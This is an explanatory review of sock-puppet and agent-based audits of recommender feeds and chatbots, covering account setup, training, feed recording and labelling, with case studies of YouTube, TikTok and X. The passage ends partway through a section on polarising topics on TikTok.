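# Sock-puppet and agent-based audits of recommender and chatbot platforms without a research API

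## What a sock-puppet audit is and why researchers use one

A sock-puppet audit is a way to study an online platform from the outside. Researchers set up accounts or browser profiles, called sock puppets, that pose as ordinary users. They make the sock puppets behave according to a plan and record what the platform serves them. Academics and journalists have run these audits on YouTube, TikTok, X, Spotify and the New York Times website, mostly to learn what recommendation software shows to different kinds of people. More recently, they have used the method on AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language.

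Researchers use sock-puppet audits because platforms personalise what they serve, adjusting it to a user's attributes and past behaviour. Two people who open TikTok at the same moment see different videos, and neither sees the other's. The company usually treats the code that picked the videos and the logs of who saw them as trade secrets. Outsiders have what computer scientists call black-box access, meaning they can supply inputs and observe outputs. Researchers learn little from looking only at their own feeds. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, pointed out that a single odd recommendation has many possible causes and is evidence about the platform only when it is part of a widespread pattern.

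### What the systems take in and give out

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large stock and ranks them for a particular user. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) divides this process into stages. Automated moderation first blocks or demotes some items. Other programs then retrieve candidates, a few hundred videos in YouTube's case, and a ranking program scores each one. The inputs include likes and blocks, the time a user spends on a video before skipping it, age and gender, the device, and the accounts the user follows.

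X has published part of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that the For You feed starts from about 1,700 posts. For each post, a model estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply, and a weighted sum of those estimates becomes the post's basic score. A platform usually has several such systems. YouTube's homepage, search results and autoplay are separate products with their own teams and objectives, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

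A consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT bases its answers on the user's message, the conversation so far and, in products with a memory, details from earlier conversations. It generates each answer on request, so researchers have no existing set of answers to download. Many chatbot companies also offer the underlying model through an API, which lets programs request data or outputs directly, but the model may answer differently there than in the app.

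### The feedback loop

Personalisation makes each output depend on earlier ones. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) give a simple model of this in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, meant to cover chatbots and search engines as well as feeds. At step t, the platform draws an item zₜ from a distribution A(s, Hₜ₋₁), where s is the set of signals about the account that the platform can see or infer, such as a stated age, and Hₜ₋₁ is the history of all items shown and actions taken so far. The user responds with an action bₜ, which depends on the item and on the user's own way of behaving, π. The pair (zₜ, bₜ) joins the history, and the platform draws the next item from A(s, Hₜ).

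When a person lingers on a dieting video, she changes which videos the platform shows her next. A month later, it is hard to tell from her feed how much of the dieting content the platform pushed and how much her own viewing prompted.

*Social Physics* (2026) describes a slower feedback loop across the whole user base, in which a recommender trained on past engagement changes what people see and therefore what they do, and their behavior becomes training data for the next version. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated this loop with data from online retail and music streaming. When simulated users accepted more recommendations, each user's consumption could become more varied, while overall demand often concentrated on popular items. The study did not observe a live platform, but its results suggest that one person's feed may not show what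 is happening across the platform.

The loop also makes experiments difficult. Past actions enter every calculation, so nobody can run exactly the same test twice, as AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) explains. Researchers also can't try every input. If a user can do only four things with each post (like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it), twenty posts allow about 1.1 trillion sequences of behaviour, without counting differences between the posts. An auditor has to choose a few histories that matter and build them on purpose.

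### From landlords to feeds

Social scientists had a method for this kind of problem long before there were feeds. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. A landlord who turns away a Black applicant can always give some other reason, so the researchers sent testers to pose as applicants and compared how landlords treated testers of different races. Others used the same design to study discrimination in hiring, mortgage lending and car sales.

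But two human testers always differ in more than race or sex, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Correspondence tests avoid these problems. The researcher writes two résumés with equal education and experience, puts the name Emily on one and Lakisha on the other, assigns them to employers at random and counts the replies. By the 2010s researchers were running such tests on software. In an early example cited in Penn HCI course slides, Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

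Sandvig and colleagues named the online version the sock-puppet audit and defined it as essentially a classic audit study that uses computer programs to impersonate users instead of hiring people. Like résumés, programs give researchers near-total control over what differs between two applicants or users, and researchers can run them thousands of times. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually concerns one company. This makes it more like an investigation than a survey and gives the company a reason to resist.

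Sandvig and colleagues, whose paper defined the sock-puppet audit, did not recommend it. They thought American computer-crime law made it unworkable in many important cases, and they preferred to pay human volunteers. Later court rulings eased that legal concern. They also asked whether false accounts might disturb the algorithm under study. A few hundred puppets should make little difference on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but they could affect a small one.

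### The alternatives

Reading a platform's code can show how it works, but it may not reveal the harm a modern recommender causes. Disclosure worked in 1984, when American regulators ordered airline reservation systems to reveal their ranking criteria after American Airlines had used its SABRE system to list its own flights first. In a modern recommender, however, Sandvig and colleagues noted that no engineer writes a line telling the program to discriminate, and that harm may arise only when the code runs on particular data.

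Bekavac and Mayer's study of X supports this. They traced the finished timeline back through a repository of roughly 615,000 lines and hit 13 dead ends, points where the running code depends on something that X did not release. The ranking models are missing. The 30 weights for different kinds of engagement are named, but all have a default value of zero, so a reader learns that X predicts replies and reposts but not which of them it rewards. Such studies are also rare. Only one of the 176 algorithm audits in a 2025 review had inspected source code. In January 2026, X published a rewritten repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. According to PPC Land, it uses an architecture taken from the company's Grok-1 language model.

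A platform can run a far better experiment than an outsider can, because only the platform can switch the algorithm off for randomly chosen real users. Twitter kept a control group of users out of the algorithmic timeline it introduced in 2016 and compared them with everyone else, in an experiment on several million people. The algorithm favoured content from right-wing parties in six of the seven countries studied, with Germany as the exception. But the company decides whether to run such an experiment and whether to publish it. Meßmer and Degeling add that the Twitter study showed what the algorithm amplified but not why.

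Researchers outside a platform can study how people actually use it by recruiting users. In a crowdsourced audit, participants use the platform and record what they see, often through a browser extension. In data donation, they hand over their own platform records or browsing logs. Both methods have sampling problems. For example, the German project DataSkop recruited volunteers through public channels to collect YouTube recommendations before the 2021 federal election, and its sample was skewed.

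Even with a perfect sample of volunteers, a researcher could not easily tell why older and younger people receive different posts. The platform may be reacting to their age or to the different things they click on. With sock puppets, the researcher can keep the clicking rule fixed and change only the stated age. This control is the main argument for the method. Its main limitation is that the puppets are at best proxies for real users, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes in *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021).

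| Design | What researchers can observe | What researchers can control |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Program logic, as far as the company releases it | Nothing on the live platform |
| Scraping | Public pages, or pages as one account sees them | Which pages to request |
| API collection | Posts and the metadata the platform chooses to release | Search terms, dates, identifiers |
| Crowdsourced audit | What participants see on their screens | The tasks participants perform, but not their histories |
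| Data donation | Records of real past use | Whom to invite |
| Platform-run experiment | Feeds and behaviour of very large samples | The algorithm itself, if the company agrees |
| Sock-puppet audit | What the platform serves to constructed accounts | Account details, behaviour and timing |

### Why a data API does not settle it

For a while, researchers usually collected data through platform APIs, which seems much easier than running false accounts. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), audits of YouTube multiplied mainly because its API had functions that suited them. Those functions are gone, and later studies imitated the approach with automated accounts. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) reports that most platforms have no suitable API or a severely limited one.

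Some large platforms now run research APIs, partly because the European Union's Digital Services Act obliges them to give researchers access to public data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) compared two of these APIs with what users see. One sock puppet collected Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election, and another collected TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German election. Of the more than 4,000 posts they gathered, the researchers could retrieve about 75% of those from TikTok and 50% of those from Instagram through the official APIs. For the retrieved posts, the APIs returned 17% of the metadata that TikTok sends to a user's browser and 42% of the metadata that Instagram sends.

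These percentages come from one account on each platform, so they describe two feeds rather than TikTok or Instagram in general. Some of the loss is also fixable. About half of the Instagram posts came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, which Meta's rules then excluded from full data access. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the posts. Deletion is harder to fix. At the last check, 54% of the political posts from the TikTok feed were still online, compared with 79% of the rest, so a researcher who queries the API later will miss posts that users saw, especially political ones.

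Even an API that returned every post with all its metadata would only show what people posted. To look up the TikTok videos, Bekavac and Mayer had to supply identifiers that their sock puppet had already collected. Researchers can use this kind of API to confirm that a video exists and see how often people played it, but not to find out whether TikTok served it to a particular account on a particular evening, or which video came before it. A study of personalisation needs that information.

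### The four working parts

Every sock-puppet audit has an account, a behaviour, a record and a comparison. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, illustrates how the first three fit together.

Each sock puppet in that study was an automated Firefox browser in an isolated container, with Kyrgyz as its preferred language. It ran on a machine physically in Kyrgyzstan and connected through a public network there. The researchers used each puppet only once, so that its viewing history could not affect the next run.

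The puppets opened the homepage, searched for terms, watched videos and chose among recommendations. Researchers call the rule for how a puppet responds to each item its behaviour policy. This is the π of the model above, but here the researcher writes it. The policy can be as crude as "watch everything to the end", or it can come from a large language model playing a described person.

The software saved every recommendation it encountered in the homepage grid, search results, autoplay queue and sidebar. It has to save them immediately because curated content is "dynamic" and short-lived, according to *Auditing Algorithms* by Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), which has the same title as an earlier work by Sandvig. The results also depend on how researchers process the saved data. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations of restaurants, cafes and bars, reports a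 preliminary positive association with a venue's presence on a third-party data provider (an odds ratio of 1.70, where 1 means no association). When the researchers corrected how they matched venue names, the same collected answers produced a null result (0.84).

Comparing feeds lets researchers draw conclusions about the platform rather than describe one feed. They may compare a puppet's feed with that of a control account that is identical except for the factor under study, or compare an account's algorithmic feed with its chronological one, as Morosini and colleagues did on X. An older study of the New York Times website, which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes, compared simulated readers with different clicking habits. One chose articles at random, while others clicked on articles that particular Twitter users had shared, and the researchers measured how much the topics recommended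 to each reader diverged.

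## From a new account to a recorded feed

Most audits of a recommender feed follow the same order. Researchers create an account or browser profile and decide what the platform can learn about its owner. In the training phase, they use the account in a way that reveals an interest and check whether the platform has picked it up. In the measurement phase, they record what the platform recommends. They then label the items by topic, political leaning or whatever else the study is about. Mistakes in the early steps are easy to miss because a badly prepared account still receives a feed that looks normal.

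### A clean account and its signals

A new account should carry nothing over from earlier ones. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, used more than 12,000 browsing sessions. The researchers ran each session in its own container, an isolated software environment, and destroyed the container when the session ended. This also deleted the cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser.

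Phone apps take more work. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones. Before each experiment they reset the phone's advertising identifier and erased the app's stored data. They registered with random email addresses, solved the occasional anti-bot puzzle by hand, skipped the screen that asks about favourite topics and denied TikTok access to the phone's contacts.

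Some audits don't use accounts. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues ran about 100,000 logged-out sock puppets for *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022). They could not feasibly create that many Google accounts, and YouTube can personalise through cookies alone. But a puppet without an account cannot state an age or subscribe to a channel, so this approach mainly suits studies of watch history.

An audit that tests how a platform responds to age needs accounts that match in every other respect. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik et al., 2026) compared the advertising that TikTok shows to minors and adults. It used pairs of accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, with the same gender, interest and German location, and ran both at the same time. The small age gap was meant to separate the effect of legal status from generational differences in taste. TikTok received the ages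 only through the birth dates entered at registration. Real 16-year-olds also reveal their age through what they watch and when, so the audit tested how TikTok treats a stated age rather than how it treats a typical teenager.

The settings that indicate an account's location should agree. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) matched each account's language and time zone to the American location of its internet connection. In their comparison of feeds with research APIs, Bekavac and Mayer located both of their puppets in Switzerland, although one followed American political accounts and the other German ones. Their recordings may therefore differ from what a voter in Ohio or Bavaria saw.

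On some platforms the list of followed accounts is the strongest signal. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, set up 20 Twitter accounts before the 2022 American midterm elections. Each began by following one Senate candidate, then twice a day followed more accounts that its existing contacts had retweeted or that Twitter suggested. The puppets never liked or posted anything. The researchers scored the authors in each feed from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In their statistical model, changing the follow list from left-leaning to right-leaning moved the average score by 1.54, while switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved it by only 0.12. An auditor who picks the follow list by hand can therefore decide much of the result in advance.

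### Training the account and checking that it worked

In the training phase, the puppet account's activity signals particular interests to the platform. Solarova and colleagues' beauty accounts searched TikTok for words such as "skincare", watched relevant videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, judged each video's relevance from text such as its title and description. Training stopped once an account had watched 25 relevant videos or considered 51 candidate videos, which gave all the accounts similar histories.

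Watching videos may not be enough to personalize an account's feed. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), accounts that passively watched partisan election videos did not receive meaningfully partisan feeds. Yan and Wu then had the accounts search for partisan channels by name before watching, which worked much better.

Researchers have to check whether the platform has inferred a puppet's interest, because a null result could otherwise mean either that the platform treats everyone alike or that it never detected the interest. Bekavac and Mayer's two puppets both followed political accounts and liked political posts, yet politics made up about 41% of the Instagram feed and only 9.7% of the TikTok feed.

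The check also needs a baseline, since some topics are common in everyone's feed. Kaplan and colleagues trained accounts on one topic each and compared them with accounts that skipped every video. Of the next 200 videos, the cooking account received 89 about cooking, and the baseline received 17. For sports betting, the counts were 89 and 3.

### Recording a feed without changing it

TikTok videos start playing as soon as they load, and the platform treats viewing time as evidence of interest. A researcher who opens a feed to inspect it may therefore change what it shows next. Scrolling past quickly does not prevent this, because skipping is also a signal.

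Kaplan and colleagues measured how strong this signal is. They recorded the next 200 videos shown to accounts with an established interest in cooking. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped everything, and 4.75% for accounts that marked cooking videos "Not Interested". Skipping through the feed just to record it would therefore weaken the interest built during the training phase.

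One solution is to request the list of recommendations without playing anything. Kaplan and colleagues found the internal address from which the TikTok app fetches its feed. They called it repeatedly to get the next 200 videos without reporting to TikTok whether the account had watched or skipped any of them. Yan and Wu used a browser to request the feed from a logged-in account, read the identifiers of the first ten videos and closed the session at once. They then looked up the videos in a separate browser. Some requests returned nothing, so ten attempts per account produced about 60 videos instead of 100.

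Tapping "Share" to get a video's web address could alter the feed, because TikTok may count the tap as a sign of interest. Kaplan and colleagues instead read the addresses from the data passing between the app and TikTok's servers.

Other auditors let the measurement affect the feed but keep its effect consistent. Solarova and colleagues' accounts used TikTok for an hour a day for ten days and kept watching relevant videos and skipping the rest, as a real user with that interest might. This is reasonable for studying what such a user would see over time, but it would not work for finding out what TikTok had inferred at a particular moment.

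The recording should include items the puppet skipped, or it will reflect the puppet's choices rather than the platform's. It should also keep each item's position, time and accompanying data. Instagram sends 236 data fields to the browser with a single post, including some about paid partnerships, limits on sharing and the detection of AI-generated content. Text data can still omit what is visible on the screen. Solarova and colleagues saved images from each video because TikTok's advertising labels sometimes appear in the images but not in the metadata.

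### Labelling what the puppets saw

A statement such as "a third of this feed was political" depends on who decided what counts as political. In small studies, two people usually label the same items independently and report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Yan and Wu reached 0.91 for the political leaning of videos but 0.78 for comments, which are short and full of pronouns that make sense only to someone who has seen the video.

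For larger collections, researchers can reuse existing ratings. Duskin and colleagues matched 90,544 tweets against lists of candidates, a dataset of election rumours, and ratings of news sites. Site ratings cover only tweets that contain links, and Twitter's algorithmic feed showed far fewer links than the chronological one, so the algorithm can look better or worse depending on the denominator. For left-leaning accounts, links to unreliable sites appeared in 0.7% of tweets in the chronological feed and 0.1% in the algorithmic feed, but they made up 3.8% of all links in the chronological feed and 9.0% in the algorithmic feed.

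Language models can label every item, including those on no existing list. Kaplan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to classify videos as on or off topic from their text. It matched the majority view of four human raters at least about 94% of the time, but it missed 21% of the cooking videos, so the reported amount of cooking content was probably too low. The puppets also used these labels to choose which videos to watch, so they skipped some they were supposed to like.

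Solarova and colleagues had a model examine three frames from each video and classify any advertising. It identified the right type of advertising in roughly 90% of 113 videos that two people checked. It did poorly on videos from the political accounts, whose feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics. The human annotators also found these videos hard to classify, and the researchers dropped politics as a topic.

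Accuracy of 90% may not be enough if the errors affect the comparison under study. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a different conclusion from human labels about 31% of the time. The risk of a different conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some models and prompts, which is worrying for political audits. These differences were most common when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to about 10%.

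This comparison treats the human labels as the truth, an assumption that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) challenges. Given the same instructions, capable models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and the disagreements were concentrated in the same texts. So a mismatch is not necessarily the model's mistake. But if labels from two reasonable labellers lead to opposite conclusions, the finding is fragile whoever is right. Auditors can test for this by having people label a sample and a second model label the whole collection, then checking whether the finding holds.

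### A hundred thousand sock puppets on YouTube

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) is the final version of an audit that tested whether YouTube recommended videos that agreed with a partisan viewer's politics, and whether following the recommendations led to more extreme material. The data date from 2022 or earlier, so the numbers describe YouTube as it was then.

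The researchers first needed a political score for each video, and they based it on who had shared the video on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those people followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L) / (R + L).

If the people who tweeted a video followed 10 left-wing and 30 right-wing figures, its slant would be (30 − 10)/40, or +0.5. The researchers divided the scale, which runs from −1 to +1, into five equal bands from very left to very right. Scoring each video separately avoids the assumption that everything on CNN is left-wing. When the researchers averaged the scores by channel, the ranking correlated at 0.95 with an existing one. The score describes a video's audience rather than its content, so a moderate video that conservatives liked to share would count as right-wing.

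In training, each puppet watched 100 random videos from one band for 30 seconds each. Together the puppets watched 9,930,110 videos, of which 23,735 were distinct. The researchers then recorded each puppet's homepage before playing anything else. YouTube's recommendations clearly followed the training, although they did not exclude the other side:

| Homepage recommendations | Very-left puppets | Very-right puppets |
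|---|---|---|
| First recommendation in the puppet's own band | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First recommendation on the puppet's own side (two bands) | 77% | 81.7% |
| First recommendation on the opposite side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| First eight recommendations in the puppet's own band | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| First eight recommendations on the opposite side | 23.0% | 14.3% |

Next, each puppet started from a random training video and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendation 20 times. For very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos rose to 1.7 times its starting level after one step, then fell to about 1.37 times that level after 20. Most of the increase came at the first step, when personalised recommendations replaced a randomly chosen video, although Haroon and colleagues describe it as an increase along the trail. There was no lasting increase for very-left puppets.

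There was little sign of a slide into extremism. Among the very-left videos that very-left puppets watched, the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and the equivalent figure for very-right puppets moved from +0.77 to +0.79. The 2022 version of the paper reported shifts of similar size (−0.80 to −0.86 and +0.78 to +0.83) and concluded that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". The 2023 version describes the changes as small and unlikely to matter for democracy. Both versions report the same number of training videos. People who cite "the Haroon study" for opposite conclusions may have read different versions.

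The researchers also checked the recommendations against a list of 4,150 channels that earlier studies had classed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic. These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, yet 36.1% of puppets encountered at least one. That share is about what a small risk adds up to over many steps. With a 2% chance at each of 20 independent steps, a third of puppets would encounter such a channel. The puppets also accepted every recommendation, unlike real viewers.

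Haroon and colleagues also saw signs of a right-wing bias. Puppets trained on centrist videos got a right or very-right video as their first homepage recommendation 44.4% of the time and a centrist one 30.1%. Just over thirty puppets trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right video also received right-leaning homepages. The algorithm may have favoured such content, or right-leaning videos may have been more plentiful or popular at the time, and the study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

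### Comment sections on TikTok

Yan and Wu's April 2025 audit was far smaller, but they checked their accounts more carefully. They wanted to know whether people with different politics see different comments under the same video. They registered 25 TikTok accounts as users aged 22 to 25, trained ten to lean left and ten to lean right, and left five untrained. On each of three days, the left-leaning accounts searched for five channels, such as Kamala Harris's and MSNBC's, and watched ten videos from each channel. The right-leaning accounts did the same with channels such as Donald Trump's and Fox News's.

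An account passed validation if more than 35% of its recommended videos were political and those on its own side outnumbered those on the other. The researchers chose 35% because earlier work suggested that TikTok devotes 30–50% of a feed to known interests. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them only after extra training. Among the accounts that passed, 45% of the videos recommended to left-leaning accounts leaned left and 5% leaned right. For right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% leaned left. Dropping the other three accounts kept failed training from blurring the comparison, but it also means the results apply to users whose feeds are already clearly partisan.

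The 17 accounts and the five untrained ones then opened the same 65 election videos, all from politically neutral channels with plenty of comments from both sides. Yan and Wu recorded the first 50 comments in order and focused on the top ten. They compared each pair of accounts' lists using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the distinct comments on two lists that appear on only one of them. Two lists of ten that differ by one comment contain 11 distinct comments, 2 of which appear on only one list, so the distance is 2/11, or 0.18. The average for every video was below 0.08, so most pairs of accounts must have seen the same ten comments.

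The order of the comments sometimes differed. For each video, Yan and Wu calculated a statistic between −1 and 1 that is positive when the orderings differ more between groups of accounts than within them. It was close to zero for most videos but above 0.25 for more than a quarter of them. TikTok therefore seems to reorder comments for different users under some videos without hiding either side's comments.

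It is much less clear whether the new order favours a user's own politics. Of the 14 videos with the strongest reordering, only five had enough comments from both sides to tell, all from the public-affairs broadcaster C-SPAN. Under some of them, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top, while the pattern for left-leaning comments was mixed. Yan and Wu rightly call this part exploratory. They ran 100 tests (ten positions on five videos for two kinds of comment), and about five would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

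### Signals from other websites

The signals described so far come from the account's settings or its behaviour on the platform. Google also collects data from other websites that use its services, and about 45% of websites use Google Analytics, its tool for measuring visits. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking*, tested whether reading news on other sites changes what YouTube recommends.

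Their puppets started with fresh browser profiles and were not logged in to Google. YouTube's homepage showed them no recommendations until they had watched something, so each puppet first watched a sports video, and the researchers then recorded its homepage. The puppets then visited 20 news articles a day for five days, accepted the tracking notices, scrolled for up to a minute and returned to YouTube. One version used Chrome, which allowed tracking, and another used Brave, which blocks it.

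Chouaki and colleagues report preliminary results, which cover only misinformation. In a test with 100 puppets, they compared the titles and transcripts of recommended videos with claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false. After the visits, the average similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and there was no such rise in Brave. They plan to study how left-wing or right-wing news affects YouTube's political recommendations in future work.

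The increase is tiny, and the researchers give no margin of error for it. A video that debunks a false claim would also resemble the claim, so higher similarity does not necessarily mean more misinformation. Chrome and Brave differ in ways other than tracking, although the lack of an increase in Brave is what one would expect if tracking were the cause.

If the effect is real, logging out is not enough to isolate a puppet. Haroon and colleagues (2022) assumed that only watch history shaped a logged-out puppet's recommendations. That was reasonable for puppets that used only YouTube. It would be riskier for a puppet that also reads the news to seem more like a real person. Auditors would have to plan and record that puppet's visits to other sites along with the videos it watches.

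## How the accounts decide what to watch, like or follow

A behaviour policy has to recognise items that would interest the imagined user and choose how to respond to them. Researchers can use a simple rule or a language model for either task, and their choice affects the findings.

### Accounts that only scroll

The simplest policy is to load the feed and do nothing else. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara used it on X around the 2024 US presidential election (*Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, 2024). Of their 120 accounts, 30 followed left-leaning media and leading Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning media and leading Republicans, 30 followed a balanced selection and 30 followed nobody. Software loaded each account's For You feed four times a day from 2 October to 19 November and saved 9.79 million posts in all, without interacting with any of them.

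Ye and colleagues kept their accounts passive for two main reasons. If an account reacts to posts, its later feed reflects those reactions as well as X's algorithm. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts would also react to different posts, making their feeds harder to compare. With passive accounts, the main planned difference between the groups was which accounts they followed.

The researchers looked at posts from authors the puppets did not follow. Partisan puppets saw more authors from their own side and fewer from the other side than balanced puppets did. Puppets that followed nobody received a right-leaning selection by default.

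Passive accounts can show how X responds to a list of follows, but not how it adapts to a user who likes some posts and ignores others. They work less well on TikTok, where skipping a video is itself a signal and where Yan and Wu's passive accounts failed to acquire partisan feeds. Yan and Wu chose searches over likes and follows partly for ethical reasons, since artificial likes and follows inflate numbers that real users see. An earlier TikTok audit by Boeker and Urman had found likes and follows to be stronger signals than watch time.

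Researchers can also use both passive and active policies. For *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), Xue, Corso and colleagues had ten youth accounts and ten adult accounts scroll through the feed and search for words close to harmful topics, collecting more than 7,000 videos. This design can separate harmful videos that TikTok recommends unprompted from those it returns in searches.

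### Fixed responses

A script lists the actions the puppet carries out, as in Haroon and colleagues' YouTube audit. Scripts are easy to repeat, but a puppet browsing a live feed must also recognise relevant videos that its programmers have never seen.

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify relevant videos and fixed rules to determine how the bots responded. Between June and August 2024 they ran 42 bots, each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. GPT-3.5 Turbo read each video's description and hashtags and decided whether it matched the bot's interest. If it did, the bot liked the video, watched it again one to three times and followed its creator. If not, the bot watched 5–10% of the video and moved on. Most bots watched about 500 videos a day for roughly a week.

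TikTok quickly adapted the bots' feeds to these interests. The researchers used a statistical method to find when the rate of matching videos changed, which was after an average of about 66 videos for the gaming bots, 93 for the bots with both interests and 140 for the food bots. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67.4% of the feeds for the gaming bots, 67.2% for the bots with both interests and 52.3% for the food bots.

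A gaming bot's next video was about gaming 68.4% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after any other video. The matching videos did not come in long runs, and TikTok seems to have mixed in other material at a fairly steady rate.

The bots with two interests responded to both in the same way, but TikTok did not show them equal amounts of each. In the researchers' model of the feed after TikTok had detected the interests, gaming made up 49% and food 18%. An audit that gives each account one interest would miss this competition between interests. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their TikTok study of minors, since real adolescents usually have several overlapping interests.

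Baumann, Arora and colleagues wanted to use bots with no interests as a baseline, but TikTok removed them. They instead used the rate of matching videos before the change point and the rate at which bots with another interest saw the topic. Of the 3,031 videos one gaming bot saw, 1,965 were about gaming and 71 were about food. A gap this large is strong evidence that TikTok responded to the bots. The exact percentages are less informative about ordinary users, because few people follow the creator of every gaming video they see.

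Results for popular hobbies may not carry over to more worrying subjects. *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) found that TikTok recommended more and more similar videos to users interested in food or beauty care. For war and mental health, it found no evidence of rabbit holes leading to extreme content.

### Learning which actions steer a feed

In the studies above, the researchers decided in advance how a puppet would show interest. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns this through reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that uses trial and error to find which actions earn the most reward. A regulator could use such a program to find out how few actions it takes to fill a feed with, say, videos that promote eating disorders.

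The program's state is a pair of scores for the current video, each between 0 and 1. One measures how closely the video matches the chosen topic, and the other measures how negative its sentiment is. For an audit of negative mental-health content, the goal would be (1, 1). The available actions are to skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost the video. After each action, TikTok shows another video, and the program receives a reward that depends on how close the new state s′ is to the goal g:

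R = 1 − distance(s′, g) / √2

The greatest possible distance between two states is the square root of 2, so the reward also lies between 0 and 1. A cheerful cat video with scores of (0.1, 0.1) would get a reward of 0.1. A rather sad video about anxiety with scores of (0.7, 0.6) would get about 0.65.

The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the present and future reward it can expect from taking action a in state s. It updates the estimate after every step:

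Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, γ sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum is the estimate for the best action a′ in the new state. Suppose the estimate for liking a video in some state is 0.4. The next video gives a reward of 0.65, and the best action from there has an estimate of 0.5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 × (0.65 + 0.45 − 0.4) = 0.47. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, in case another action is better.

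Standard Q-learning assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. This is a theoretical weakness in a personalised feed, because TikTok's next recommendation also depends on the account's history, which *AutoLike*'s state does not include. Liking an anxiety video may affect a new account differently from one that has already liked fifty of them.

On live TikTok, Le and colleagues replaced the learning program with a simple rule. The account liked a video if the classifier's confidence was above 0.5 and otherwise skipped it. The learning program would have needed many thousands of videos for each topic and setting, and at about 30 seconds a video, even 1,000 would take more than eight hours. TikTok also stopped some accounts from watching more. The account continued until it had been shown at least 100 videos and had liked four of the last ten, then skipped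 through 50 more.

The eight experiments included a control account that only scrolled. By about the hundredth video, the account seeking pets had seen three times as many relevant videos as the control, and the account seeking sports had seen twice as many. An account seeking sad videos on any topic did no better than the control. Accounts seeking sad videos on a specific topic did somewhat better. The one seeking sad mental-health videos had seen twice as many relevant videos as the control after 125 videos and three times as many by the end.

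Le and colleagues suggest that TikTok personalises by topic rather than mood. That is plausible, but each experiment was a single run with one account. The classifier also labelled sentiment correctly in only 78% of a hand-checked sample of 126 videos, so some of the "sad" account's likes went to the wrong videos. The results show that liking can steer a TikTok feed, but not that reinforcement learning steers it better than a simple rule.

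### Polarising topics on TikTok

Newer language models can recognise which side a video takes as well as its subject, which Pecher, Tuna and colleagues needed for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They gave 64 accounts an interest in flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and a position for or against. In US politics, "support" meant the political right and "oppose" meant the left. They later added four accounts interested in both sides of US politics. Cooking was the neutral topic.

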